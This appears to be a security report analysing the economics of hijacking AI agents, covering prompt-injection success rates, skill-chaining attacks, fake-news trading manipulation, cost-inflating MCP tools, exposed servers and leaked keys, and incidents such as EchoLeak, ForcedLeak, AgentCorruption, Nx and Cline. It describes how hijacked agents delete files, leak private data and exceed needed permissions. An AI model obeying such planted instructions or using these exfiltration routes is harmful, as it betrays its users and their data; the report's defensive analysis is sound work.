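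These are close to worst cases, because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test. Real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose them. But the difference between 0.1% and 57% for the same model shows how much an attacker can gain by preparing for a particular target.

When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic's filters pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger version of Shade came from an answer by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. An attacker therefore needs to beat only the weakest model that a product uses. Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier Claude models, which may explain why only Opus 4.8 was hijacked.

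### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1.5% after 15 attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. A defence that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 would therefore probably let at least one through against an attacker who could try 1,000 times at no cost.

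The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model which show that real attempts are not independent.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| If attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time on average. If every agent has the same 1% weakness, at least one of 100 attempts on a single agent will succeed 63% of the time. If one agent in 100 is always hijacked and the other 99 never are, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent will succeed only 1% of the time, because repeating the attack on the same agent never changes the result.

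Anthropic's results look like a mixture of the two. All 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 coding scenarios, though the chance of that in any one scenario would be about four in a billion if attempts were independent and each had a 9.26% chance of success. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If those attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 26 scenarios.

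This matters most to an attacker who wants one particular victim. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, someone who sends one message to each of 100,000 agents can expect 100 hijackings, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But dependence makes the total less predictable. If all the agents run the same model in a similar way, one message may hijack thousands of them or none, and an attacker with little money may run out after several failures.

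An attacker can still profit by continuing after the early attempts fail. In the Opus 4.5 figures, 44% of the cases that withstood the first ten attempts were hijacked during the next 90, or roughly 0.65% per attempt. If the target is the office assistant with five connections, worth $400 to the attacker, another attempt is still worth about $2.60 and costs one cent, so cost alone would not stop the attacker for a long time.

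The risk of detection might deter repeated attempts. Suppose each extra attempt carries a one-in-1,000 chance that the provider notices the instruction and blocks it for every customer. An attacker who expects to make $34,000 from the wider campaign then risks an average of $34 per extra attempt to gain $2.60. A mass attacker should therefore try each target once or twice and move on, while a spy with a single target has less to lose.

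### Whether extra tools make hijacking easier

If new connections also make an agent easier to hijack, profits rise faster than the office-assistant example suggests. If the success rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the profit from attacking the assistant with five connections would be $74,000 instead of $34,000.

No contest or system card discussed here isolates the effect of the number of tools, which would require repeating the same attacks on the same agent with two, five and then ten tools. The available evidence concerns the kind of tool. On Gray Swan's collection, the success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was zero for agents that call tools, 0.3% for coding agents and 4.1% for agents that control a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports an even larger difference for the older Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a coding test, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded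 when the model controlled a screen.

Shade succeeded in 9.26% of coding attempts against Fable 5.1 but only 0.07% of those that involved a screen, so screen control is not always the weak point. Which ability is more vulnerable depends on the attacks the tester uses. An attacker can target either ability in an agent that has both, so that agent is probably at least as easy to hijack as one with only the more vulnerable ability.

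Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, tested multi-step attacks by writing sets of malicious skill files for agents to use in sequence. In one example, the user asks for a summary of some files and wants to keep the originals. The first skill leads the agent to write a progress note that includes the false claim that an original is ready for deletion. A later skill has the agent act on the note, so it deletes the file after writing a good summary.

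Across six models, these chains succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). On GPT-5.4, they succeeded in 84.3%. When Dong and colleagues merged the same workflow into one skill, the rate dropped to 17.4%, and when they injected the instruction directly, it was 3.5%. The agents did their ordinary work about as well as before, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

Dong and colleagues also show why the note is so hard to judge. Suppose an agent decides whether to act by looking only at the note and its immediate context. Then

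false approvals + false refusals ≥ 1 − TV,

where the two error rates are shares of forbidden and permitted cases, and TV is the same measure of difference that Pant and colleagues used. If the note looks identical whether or not the user allowed the deletion, TV is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%. The agent can avoid this by going back to the user's original request.

The experiment shows that splitting an attack across several steps can make it far more effective. However, the attacker wrote all the malicious skills, knew roughly what task the user would give, and tested the chain in advance, and the victim had to install the skills. The result therefore doesn't show that harmless tools have the same effect. An agent that passes notes between its mailbox, files and payment account may have a similar weakness, but these figures don't measure how large it would be.

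Researchers need a separate measure for the damage an attack does. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 14 attack techniques on six systems that answer questions from company databases, including Google's BigQuery and Databricks Genie. They scored blast radius, errors in the answers and wasted computing separately from the success rate.

Connecting an agent to a database can increase both the chance of a hijack and the damage it does. Table cells and column descriptions can hold planted instructions, so a new database may give attackers another way in. The damage grows if the agent logs in through a shared account with wider access than the person asking the question. An agent may also reveal a secret by combining several answers that are harmless separately. Ordinary access controls may miss this because they check one query at a time.

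Better models alone may not prevent hijacking. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites MCP Security Bench, a test in which models that were better at using tools were sometimes easier to attack. For now, the most reasonable assumption is that a connection makes attacks more likely to succeed if it brings in text from strangers, and mainly increases the damage they do if it only lets the agent do something new, such as make a payment.

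### Forcing trades with fake news

Few experiments put a price on an attack. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, did so for agents that trade shares. Their attacker can only post messages on the public sources where the agent collects its news. The messages report false events, such as a regulator's decision or an executive's arrest, and give the agent no instructions. The agent then follows its owner's orders correctly, using false information.

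Wang and Saxena tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Fake news changed 62% of decisions on average, compared with 14% for ordinary planted instructions, and two short messages worked on all 15 stocks. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather old model. But when they hid their strongest messages among real headlines, four models from three companies still changed their decisions in 46–72% of trials.

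To estimate what this is worth, the researchers replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. Each agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000.

| Item | Amount | How they arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing and posting a message | Under a cent for the text, and almost nothing to post | Estimated |
| Orders that the message forces | About $16,000 per agent | Measured in the replay |
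| Effect on the price the agent gets | $5–20 per agent | Estimated |
| Profit from trading ahead of the agents | About $10 per agent | Estimated |
| Cost of reaching another agent | $0 | Follows from using one public post |

The $16,000 is the size of each agent's trade, not the attacker's profit. To profit, the attacker has to trade before the agents do and benefit from the small price change they cause. With 1,000 agents, a message would trigger $16 million in orders but earn the attacker perhaps $10,000, or about $5,000 if only half the agents respond.

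Even that requires a brokerage account and money to trade with, and the attacker in the experiment has neither. A message about one company also rarely affects trades in another, so the attacker has to write a separate message for each stock. Regulators already treat such posts as market manipulation, and someone who repeatedly trades just before false reports appear leaves records with a broker, which is a serious drawback for an attack that otherwise costs almost nothing.

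A single false message made little difference to the victims' returns. Two months of false good news left them $1,309 better off on average, because most of the six stocks rose, but it also exposed them to larger falls. False bad news cost them an average of $309. The victim's loss would be a poor estimate of the attacker's gain in this experiment, since the victim sometimes made money.

### Running up the victim's bill

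Some attacks cost the victim money without paying the attacker anything. An agent's owner usually pays for each token that the model processes, so a long tool result costs money again with every later call that includes it. Zhang and colleagues studied malicious tools that exploit this. If the first input has P tokens and each tool result adds T more, the total input over N calls is

N·P + [N(N − 1)/2]·T.

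Suppose P is 1,000 and T is 2,000. Ten calls then use 100,000 tokens, and twenty use 400,000. At the $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), doubling the number of calls quadruples the bill from $0.80 to $3.20, before any discount for repeated text.

In 243 test runs by Zhang and colleagues, the most expensive session cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than $0.025. The attacker needed to control a tool that the agent already used, but didn't need a stolen password.

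A malicious tool can also make the model write far more than it needs to. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered MCP servers so that agents made long series of wordy calls before getting the answer. In the most extreme case, the average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The agents still finished their tasks, so the owner might not notice the attack until the bill arrived. With one model, the attack met its goal and the user got a correct answer in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal completion rate of 98.1%.

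The cost per session is small despite the large multiples. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost about $2.29. To cost a company $100,000 at $3.40 a session, an attacker would need more than 29,000 sessions, and a spending limit could end the attack long before that. A thief has no reason to run this attack, but a competitor or someone with a grudge might, and an extortionist could demand payment to stop.

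A related attack does benefit the attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment called LeechHijack, in which a malicious tool gives the victim's agent extra work. If that work is useful to the attacker, the victim pays for the attacker's computing, much as in the LLMjacking that followed the LiteLLM attack. In each session, the attacker gains at most what they would otherwise have paid for the same computing, so this attack too is profitable only on a large scale.

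### Finding what is worth extorting

Stolen data often earn little because someone has to find the valuable parts. Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Unlock New Paths to Monetizing Exploits* that a language model can do this separately for each victim. They had a model search the public emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. It found, without human help, sensitive personal information that a criminal could use for blackmail.

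As a rough example, suppose a mailbox holds 10,000 messages of 500 tokens each. A person who spends ten seconds on each message needs about 28 hours to read them all, which costs over $400 at $15 an hour. Processing the whole mailbox costs $40 with a model priced at $8 per million tokens, and $4 with a model at a tenth of that price. If the mailbox is worth $20 to an attacker, only the cheaper model is profitable, with $16 left over.

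An attacker who uses stolen model accounts pays even less. But after finding a secret, an extortionist still has to contact the victim, make a believable threat and collect the money without getting caught. The victim may also refuse to pay, as most did after the MOVEit breach. Making secrets cheaper to find should therefore increase the number of people extortionists approach more than the number who pay.

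### From a laboratory rate to a profit

The 0.1% success rate that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Fable 5.1 happens to match the rate in the office-assistant example. That doesn't make the example's $34,000 profit realistic, because testers make sure that the model sees the attack and a real attacker can't guarantee that.

If one message in five reaches an agent, the real success rate is 0.02%, and an attack on 100,000 assistants with five connections makes $2,000 after costs. If half of the hijacked agents also hold nothing the attacker can sell, the same attack loses $2,000. With Opus 5's rate of 0.4%, it would make money in both cases. Whether the attack is profitable depends as much on how many messages reach an agent and how many agents hold something the attacker can sell as on the model, and contests don't measure those two factors.

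Laboratory attackers also have different aims from thieves. A contest entrant succeeds when the agent takes a forbidden action, even if the action would earn nothing. Entrants can fail hundreds of times without consequences, while a criminal has fewer chances and must also find a buyer or move money. However, a criminal can choose the victims who have the most to steal.

The experiments are more reliable for comparing defences than for predicting crime. If the same attacks succeed a quarter as often on one model as on another, a company that switches to the safer model probably becomes a less profitable target, although a new attack could reverse the models' ranking. How much less profitable depends on what a hijacked agent can reach, and in these tests the researchers chose the agents' tools and data.

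## How much access deployed agents hold

Whoever deploys an agent chooses its tools and data, and nobody keeps a register of those choices. Researchers can observe only what is publicly exposed, such as servers reachable from the internet, configuration files in open repositories, and accidentally leaked keys. Their counts therefore mostly miss agents that companies connect through private settings.

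The number of available connections has grown very fast. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* cites a directory that listed 714 MCP servers in January 2025 and 16,098 that July. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) had collected 78,302 candidate server projects by June 2026. Many of these projects are trivial or abandoned. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) started with 148,919 GitHub repositories related to the protocol and kept 33,319 after removing those that showed little sign of serious work.

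### Servers that anyone can reach

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a scan that found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. About 41% let any caller use their tools without a credential, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth.

An open server may still be worth nothing to an attacker. Most of the open servers in the researchers' random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which would have given any caller over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

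The researchers could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw in its login process. These servers may be less secure than average, because the test left out 316 servers protected by strict company access controls.

In *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent researcher Padilla went further and tried out the tools. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 live servers, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Some would have let a stranger run database commands or reach the server's internal network. Of the 414 servers, 92% lacked OAuth, compared with 70% in the earlier scan. Part of the gap is probably because Padilla excluded servers that rejected the first request for lack of a credential. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily open. In one of Padilla's four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools with no credential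 at all.

Three days after that scan, 42% of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla reads this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Their short life also makes them poorer targets, since an attacker may have only days to find and use one. But a server normally gives a structured list of its tools to anyone who can connect, so an attacker can check what an open server does before deciding whether to attack it.

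Vulnerabilities look much rarer in studies of source code. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examined 15,452 servers for paths that could carry untrusted text to a dangerous operation or leak private data, and confirmed 118 in 87 servers, about 0.6% of the sample. Padilla looked for more kinds of flaw, including deployment mistakes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Neither rate is weighted by server popularity. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, reports over 100,000 downloads of one vulnerable server for the Postgres database before its removal from Docker Hub in early 2026. Even allowing for automated downloads, a flaw in that server probably mattered more than flaws in dozens of obscure ones.

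### Keys in configuration files

An MCP server usually needs a credential for the system behind it, regardless of how it authenticates its callers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analysed over 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells protection for such credentials, though the figures come from published code, not a customer survey. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that many outside services don't support OAuth, so users have to give the server a fixed key, often through a configuration file.

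Some of those files end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub during 2025. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. It partly blames official setup guides, several of which tell users to put the key directly in a file that developers tend to publish with their code.

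The 24,008 MCP secrets are a tiny fraction of the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. Keys for AI services made up 1,275,105 of the total, up 81% from the year before. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of the MCP secrets (8.8%) worked when it found them. Others may have worked too, because it has no way to test many types of key.

These credentials vary widely in value to a thief. Common types included keys for web search, which are worth little more than the searches they pay for, and database logins, which may give access to a company's customer records. GitGuardian also found over 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, the personal agent formerly called Clawdbot, including a token that exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

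Leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested a set of keys that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. If owners keep revoking them at that pace, the number of working keys will take almost eight more years to halve. Some probably belong to abandoned projects with nothing left to steal, but their owners could have cancelled them without losing anything.

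### What published skills ask for

Skill files give agents permissions as well as instructions. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 published skills for actions beyond what their task needed, and confirmed such actions in 6,590, or just under 10%. Some of these skills collected more data than necessary, and a slightly larger number carried out unnecessary operations.

An earlier scan, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), collected 31,132 skills in December 2025 and found high-severity problems in 5.2%. It excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories had already disappeared. Marketplaces and users tend to remove malicious skills once they notice them, so the rate among all skills ever published may be higher, though skills removed quickly had little time to reach users. Both scans count published skills and don't measure how many agents loaded them.

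*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by examining 2,660 public setups for coding agents, each with at least two kinds of component, such as skills, tool connections or helper agents. The researchers, most of them at the software company Red Hat, found that 2.5% of setups gave the agent advance approval to run a very broad range of commands. In about 3.8%, a skill requested broad approval of its own, and some setups fell into both groups. Almost a quarter of the setups with MCP connections loaded at least one server without fixing its version, so a poisoned update could reach them automatically, as one reached LiteLLM's build pipeline.

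These rates are lower than one might expect given the alarm about agents. But an agent without advance approval can still ask its user for permission, and repository files don't record how often the user grants it.

### Whether one agent holds all three capabilities

An agent becomes much more valuable to a data thief when it can access private data, read outside content and send data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) measured how many tools provide each of these capabilities. The researchers collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools, had a language model classify the tools from their descriptions, and checked the results by hand. They then had an agent call each of the 5,666 tools flagged this way, and 1,062 worked.

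| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside content | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

27% of servers had at least one of these capabilities, but only two had all three. That count of two is almost certainly too low. The testers confirmed only 20 of 54 communication and email servers as able to send data out, although most such servers exist to send messages. Many tools probably failed only because the testers had no suitable account to connect. An ordinary email connection may also provide all three capabilities by itself.

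Agents also combine servers. Suppose somebody picks servers at random from the 1,360, and each has only the capabilities that passed the test. The chance that the selection covers all three is

| Servers connected | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

The chance rises about 140-fold between one server and ten if the servers are chosen at random. Real users choose less randomly, and someone who wants an agent to handle correspondence will pick exactly the tools that complete the set.

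Pynt, which sells security for software interfaces, made a similar calculation for more than 280 popular servers. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, its estimate of the risk rises from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. Ten independent risks of 9% would combine to 61%, so Pynt seems to have also counted dangerous combinations of servers. A vendor's estimate is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the trend matches the calculation above.

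*Parasites in the Toolchain* tested whether such combinations can be exploited in practice. The test used ten sets of three tools, nine of which spanned different servers, with instructions planted in content the agent would read and requests for user approval switched off. Private data left the agent in 36 of 100 attempts, and nine of the ten sets leaked at least once. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 resisted every attempt, so access to the tools does not guarantee that the theft will succeed.

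Counting servers also gives an obscure project the same weight as a popular one. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated their use from download figures. Tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Such a tool can read a stranger's web page, open any account where the user is logged in, and fill in a form that sends data out.

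Software work accounted for 90% of downloads. A coding agent typically reads private code, looks things up online and can publish changes, so it again has all three capabilities. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a tool, but they suggest that the most popular agents are much broader than the average server.

Personal assistants are the clearest case. OpenClaw has all three capabilities by design, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of active deployments. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the model and the program that runs its tools share full control of the computer, with no barrier between them.

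Access also concentrates in services that host tools for many customers. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, that exposed a token with far too much access. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers.

### Permissions that nobody uses

No public measurement shows what share of their granted permissions AI agents ever use. The nearest figures concern other software and people. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

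In an older report based on more than 500 risk assessments, Microsoft classed over half of cloud identities as "super admins" with every available permission. It also counted ten program accounts for every human account. Microsoft sells identity software, and organisations that ask for a risk assessment may have more problems than others.

Veza, which sells tools for managing access, reported in 2026 that 38% of accounts at identity providers were dormant and that the average worker held 96,000 entitlements. The entitlement count probably treats permission to open each file or record as separate, which overstates how much access workers have. Both figures come from Veza's own unpublished data from large organisations. Still, an agent that acts with its user's full access inherits all those permissions.

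Developers do narrow access in one respect, by giving agents tools for only some of a service's operations. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official MCP servers in which the tools offered a median of 19% of the operations that the underlying service allowed. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use only the operations its tools offer, but one who steals the server's key can bypass the tools and do whatever the key permits, which may be everything the service allows.

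Agents do not always choose the least powerful tool that would do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of 11 agents picked the more powerful one over 30% of the time. Removing an unneeded tool is therefore safer than trusting the agent not to use it.

### How unevenly access is spread

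The number of integrations that a typical company or user connects to an agent is also unknown. Tounoussi and colleagues collected 9,200 entries from the configuration files of projects that use MCP servers, but they left the question of which servers people combine for future research. The entries also show only what developers configured in public. Identity providers and vendors of hosted agents have better records because they store the actual access grants.

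The available evidence suggests that access is distributed very unevenly. The median setup in Kapner and colleagues' sample had six components and the largest had 500, though a component may be a skill or a helper agent and need not hold any access. The data that the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm stole from 6,943 machines is more informative. GitGuardian found that about 70% of the machines held ten secrets or fewer, while 5% held more than 100. About 59% of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers, and only about one in nine of the unique secrets was confirmed as still working. But any agent running on a machine in that top 5% could probably have read more than 100 secrets without any formal integration.

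Suppose that 95 of every 100 office assistants have only the mailbox, worth $20 to an attacker, and five have all five connections, worth $400. The average is $39, and the five hold just over half of the total value. For a mass attacker who pays one cent per attempt, only the average matters. For an attacker who spends $1 researching each target and succeeds 1% of the time, a random assistant yields an average of 39 cents and a fully connected one $4, so the attack is profitable only if the attacker can tell which assistants are fully connected. Defenders also benefit from identifying them, because disconnecting the payment account from those five would remove a quarter of the total value.

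## Documented compromises of AI agents

Security researchers carried out most of the well-known hijackings of AI agents. They used their own test accounts, reported the flaw to the vendor and usually published after it was fixed. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible and show what data it could reach, but they are weak evidence that it would be profitable. Publicly documented attacks with real victims are rarer, and most of them relied more on malware than on planted instructions.

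### Demonstrations of data theft

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, a demonstration of an attack that started with an ordinary email from outside the company. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Copilot found the email while collecting material for an answer, followed the instructions in it and gathered other data that the employee could see.

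Getting the data out was harder. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and a rule that removes outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot could automatically contact only approved addresses, so the researchers sent the data through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed it to their own server. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own systems and knew of nobody who had used the attack against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

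Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while it scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. Both scores reflect how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm it could do. They don't account for what an attacker could earn or the work of sorting and selling the stolen mail.

In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers used a similar email against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The email's hidden text contained instructions to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's company might have seen no trace of it. Only OpenAI was well placed to detect such a theft before the attacker received the data. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it.

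GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and change a user's repositories, so an attacker who misdirects the agent needs no other tool to get private data out. In May 2025 the security start-up Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue (a bug report or request) in a public test repository where anyone could post one. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it copied information from the user's private repositories into a proposed change to the public one. Anyone could then read the test user's salary, private project names and plans to move abroad.

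Invariant found nothing in GitHub's server to patch, because the user's token permitted every request. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional mode in which the agent doesn't see public issues written by people who lack permission to change the repository. The attack also needed a careless user. Agents normally ask for approval before using a tool, but Invariant pointed out that many people click "always allow".

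In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Agentforce could contact only domains on an approved list, but Noma found one whose registration had expired and bought it for $5. Noma submitted instructions for the agent through a public form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and sent contact details from the test company's sales records to Noma's domain. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce.

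That $5 could have given an attacker a way to get data out of every company that relied on the same list. The attacker would still have had to send each company an enquiry, but a program can fill in a form for a fraction of a cent.

### AgentCorruption, a demonstration that reached a whole region

AgentCore is AWS's platform for running customers' AI agents. It runs each user session in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the session's code from other sessions. On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity published AgentCorruption, a demonstration that an attacker could get from one public agent to every other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region.

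Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AgentCorruption* that Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests and asked it in a chat for the temporary credentials that AWS issues to each agent. The agent sent them to the researchers' server. Eswar (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* that the researchers then worked from their own computer and no longer needed the agent.

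The credentials came with a role, AWS's name for a set of permissions, and the default role gave access to far more than the agent that held it. The researchers could list the region's other agents, download their source code, start agents meant only for a company's internal use, read private conversations and collect keys for connected services. They could also change other agents' long-term memory, and they planted notes that made an agent check a website the researchers controlled for instructions before every answer. Such a note keeps working until somebody finds it, even though the stolen credentials expire within hours.

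Suppose a company runs a public chatbot worth $20 to an attacker and ten internal assistants worth $400 each. Hijacking the chatbot yields $20 if it has a narrow role, but could yield up to $4,020 with the old default role, for the same cost to the attacker. Keeping sensitive data out of the chatbot would not have helped, because the attacker only needed its credentials.

Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS moved new agents to a stricter version of the credential service, which a simple web tool can't easily use. The role changed between five and nine months after Zenity reported it. Zenity found it unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September, when it no longer allowed an agent to start other agents, read their private conversations or open AWS's store of secrets.

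AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. It called the behaviour "expected and documented" and closed Zenity's first report as merely informative. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside the virtual machine can read the credentials. It makes customers responsible for limiting permissions and preventing prompt injection, and tells them not to use automatically generated permissions in production. Zenity blames the platform, because any tool that could send traffic out could reach the credentials.

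AWS chose the broad default role, though it is right that customers could have written a narrower one and that its documentation told them to. It also had an early warning. On 17 November 2025, eight weeks before Zenity's report on the role, Unit 42 reported similarly broad roles that AWS's setup toolkit created automatically. AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation and saying that nobody should ever use those roles in production. Narrowing the default is more effective because it also protects people who never read the warning.

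AgentCorruption did not cross from one customer to another, so it was not a break-in at a hub. AWS told reporters that access to another account requires explicit authorisation. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) mentions no known use by criminals. Zenity built the first agent itself. Probably only AWS knows how many customers had a public agent with the default role and a suitable tool.

### Nx, an attack that used developers' own agents

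Nx is a free tool for building large software projects, with more than four million weekly downloads at the time of the attack. On 26 August 2025, somebody published malicious versions, which stayed on npm for about four hours. The maintainers traced the attack to an automated check on GitHub that could run text from the title of a proposed change as a command. An outsider used this flaw to steal the project's publishing token. No AI agent was involved at this stage.

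On developers' computers, the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens, other keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the AI coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and instructions to look for files that might contain secrets. The malware then created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded what it had found. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of these repositories.

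The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. The cloud security company Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, most of them belonging to organisations. Google later described an intruder who used a developer's stolen token to gain full control of one company's AWS account within three days, then copied data and destroyed systems. The intruder gained that control through an automated role that could create new administrators.

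The AI agents probably added little to the damage. Malware that runs with a developer's permissions can already read the developer's files, so the agents gave it no new access and only saved the attackers some of the work of searching. GitGuardian found at least one of the three agents on about a third of the infected machines, and some agents refused the request to search. The malware took the GitHub tokens with ordinary code, and those tokens made the later thefts possible.

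Nx's maintainers replaced the stolen token and moved to a release system that doesn't need a long-lived one. GitHub took down the public repositories after about eight hours, but other people could copy the secrets in the meantime. There is no reliable public figure for what the attackers earned.

### Cline, a demonstration that became an attack

Cline is a coding agent with several million users. Its maintainers used another agent, built on Claude, to sort GitHub issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone could run commands on the sorting agent's machine by putting instructions in an issue's title. That agent had no permission to publish software, but its machine shared a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. The release job held publishing tokens, which also worked for the main releases.

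Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no reply and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent the same day and began cancelling the exposed tokens, but in its account of the incident it admits that it cancelled the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. People and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Cline then withdrew the version, cancelled the right token and switched to short-lived credentials for its releases.

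The intruder's known gain was surprisingly small. They could have installed almost anything on those machines, but they installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that is free. There is no sign that the attack made money, although OpenClaw is itself an agent with wide access, and those users had not asked for it.

According to Khan, someone found the tests Khan had run on a copy of the project and repeated them against Cline itself. If so, the attacker used planted text to hijack a working agent and eventually put unwanted software on thousands of machines, which makes Cline the closest of these attacks to the office-assistant example. The case also shows how research can help attackers. Working out the whole chain took skill, but copying it took very little, so Khan's tests did most of the initial work for the next attacker. Keeping quiet would not have removed the flaw, though, and Cline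 had more than five weeks to act before Khan published.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. By later that month, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,000 skills and Koi's count had risen to 824, or about 8%.

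Many of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency or video tools. Their instructions presented an infostealer as a program the skill needed to work. The infostealer could take anything the user's account on the computer could access, including saved passwords, wallets and the keys that OpenClaw used. It had its own way to send data out, so limiting the agent's tools for sending data would not have stopped it.

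A false requirement of this kind can deceive a person as easily as a model. An agent may install the program itself or pass the request to its user, who trusts it because it comes from a familiar assistant. A model that resists planted instructions well therefore gives only partial protection.

Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account at least a week old, so an attacker whose skill was removed could easily post another. OpenClaw's developers removed the skills that researchers reported and began checking new ones with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Scanning is less reliable when the skill contains only text and the harmful program is on another website.

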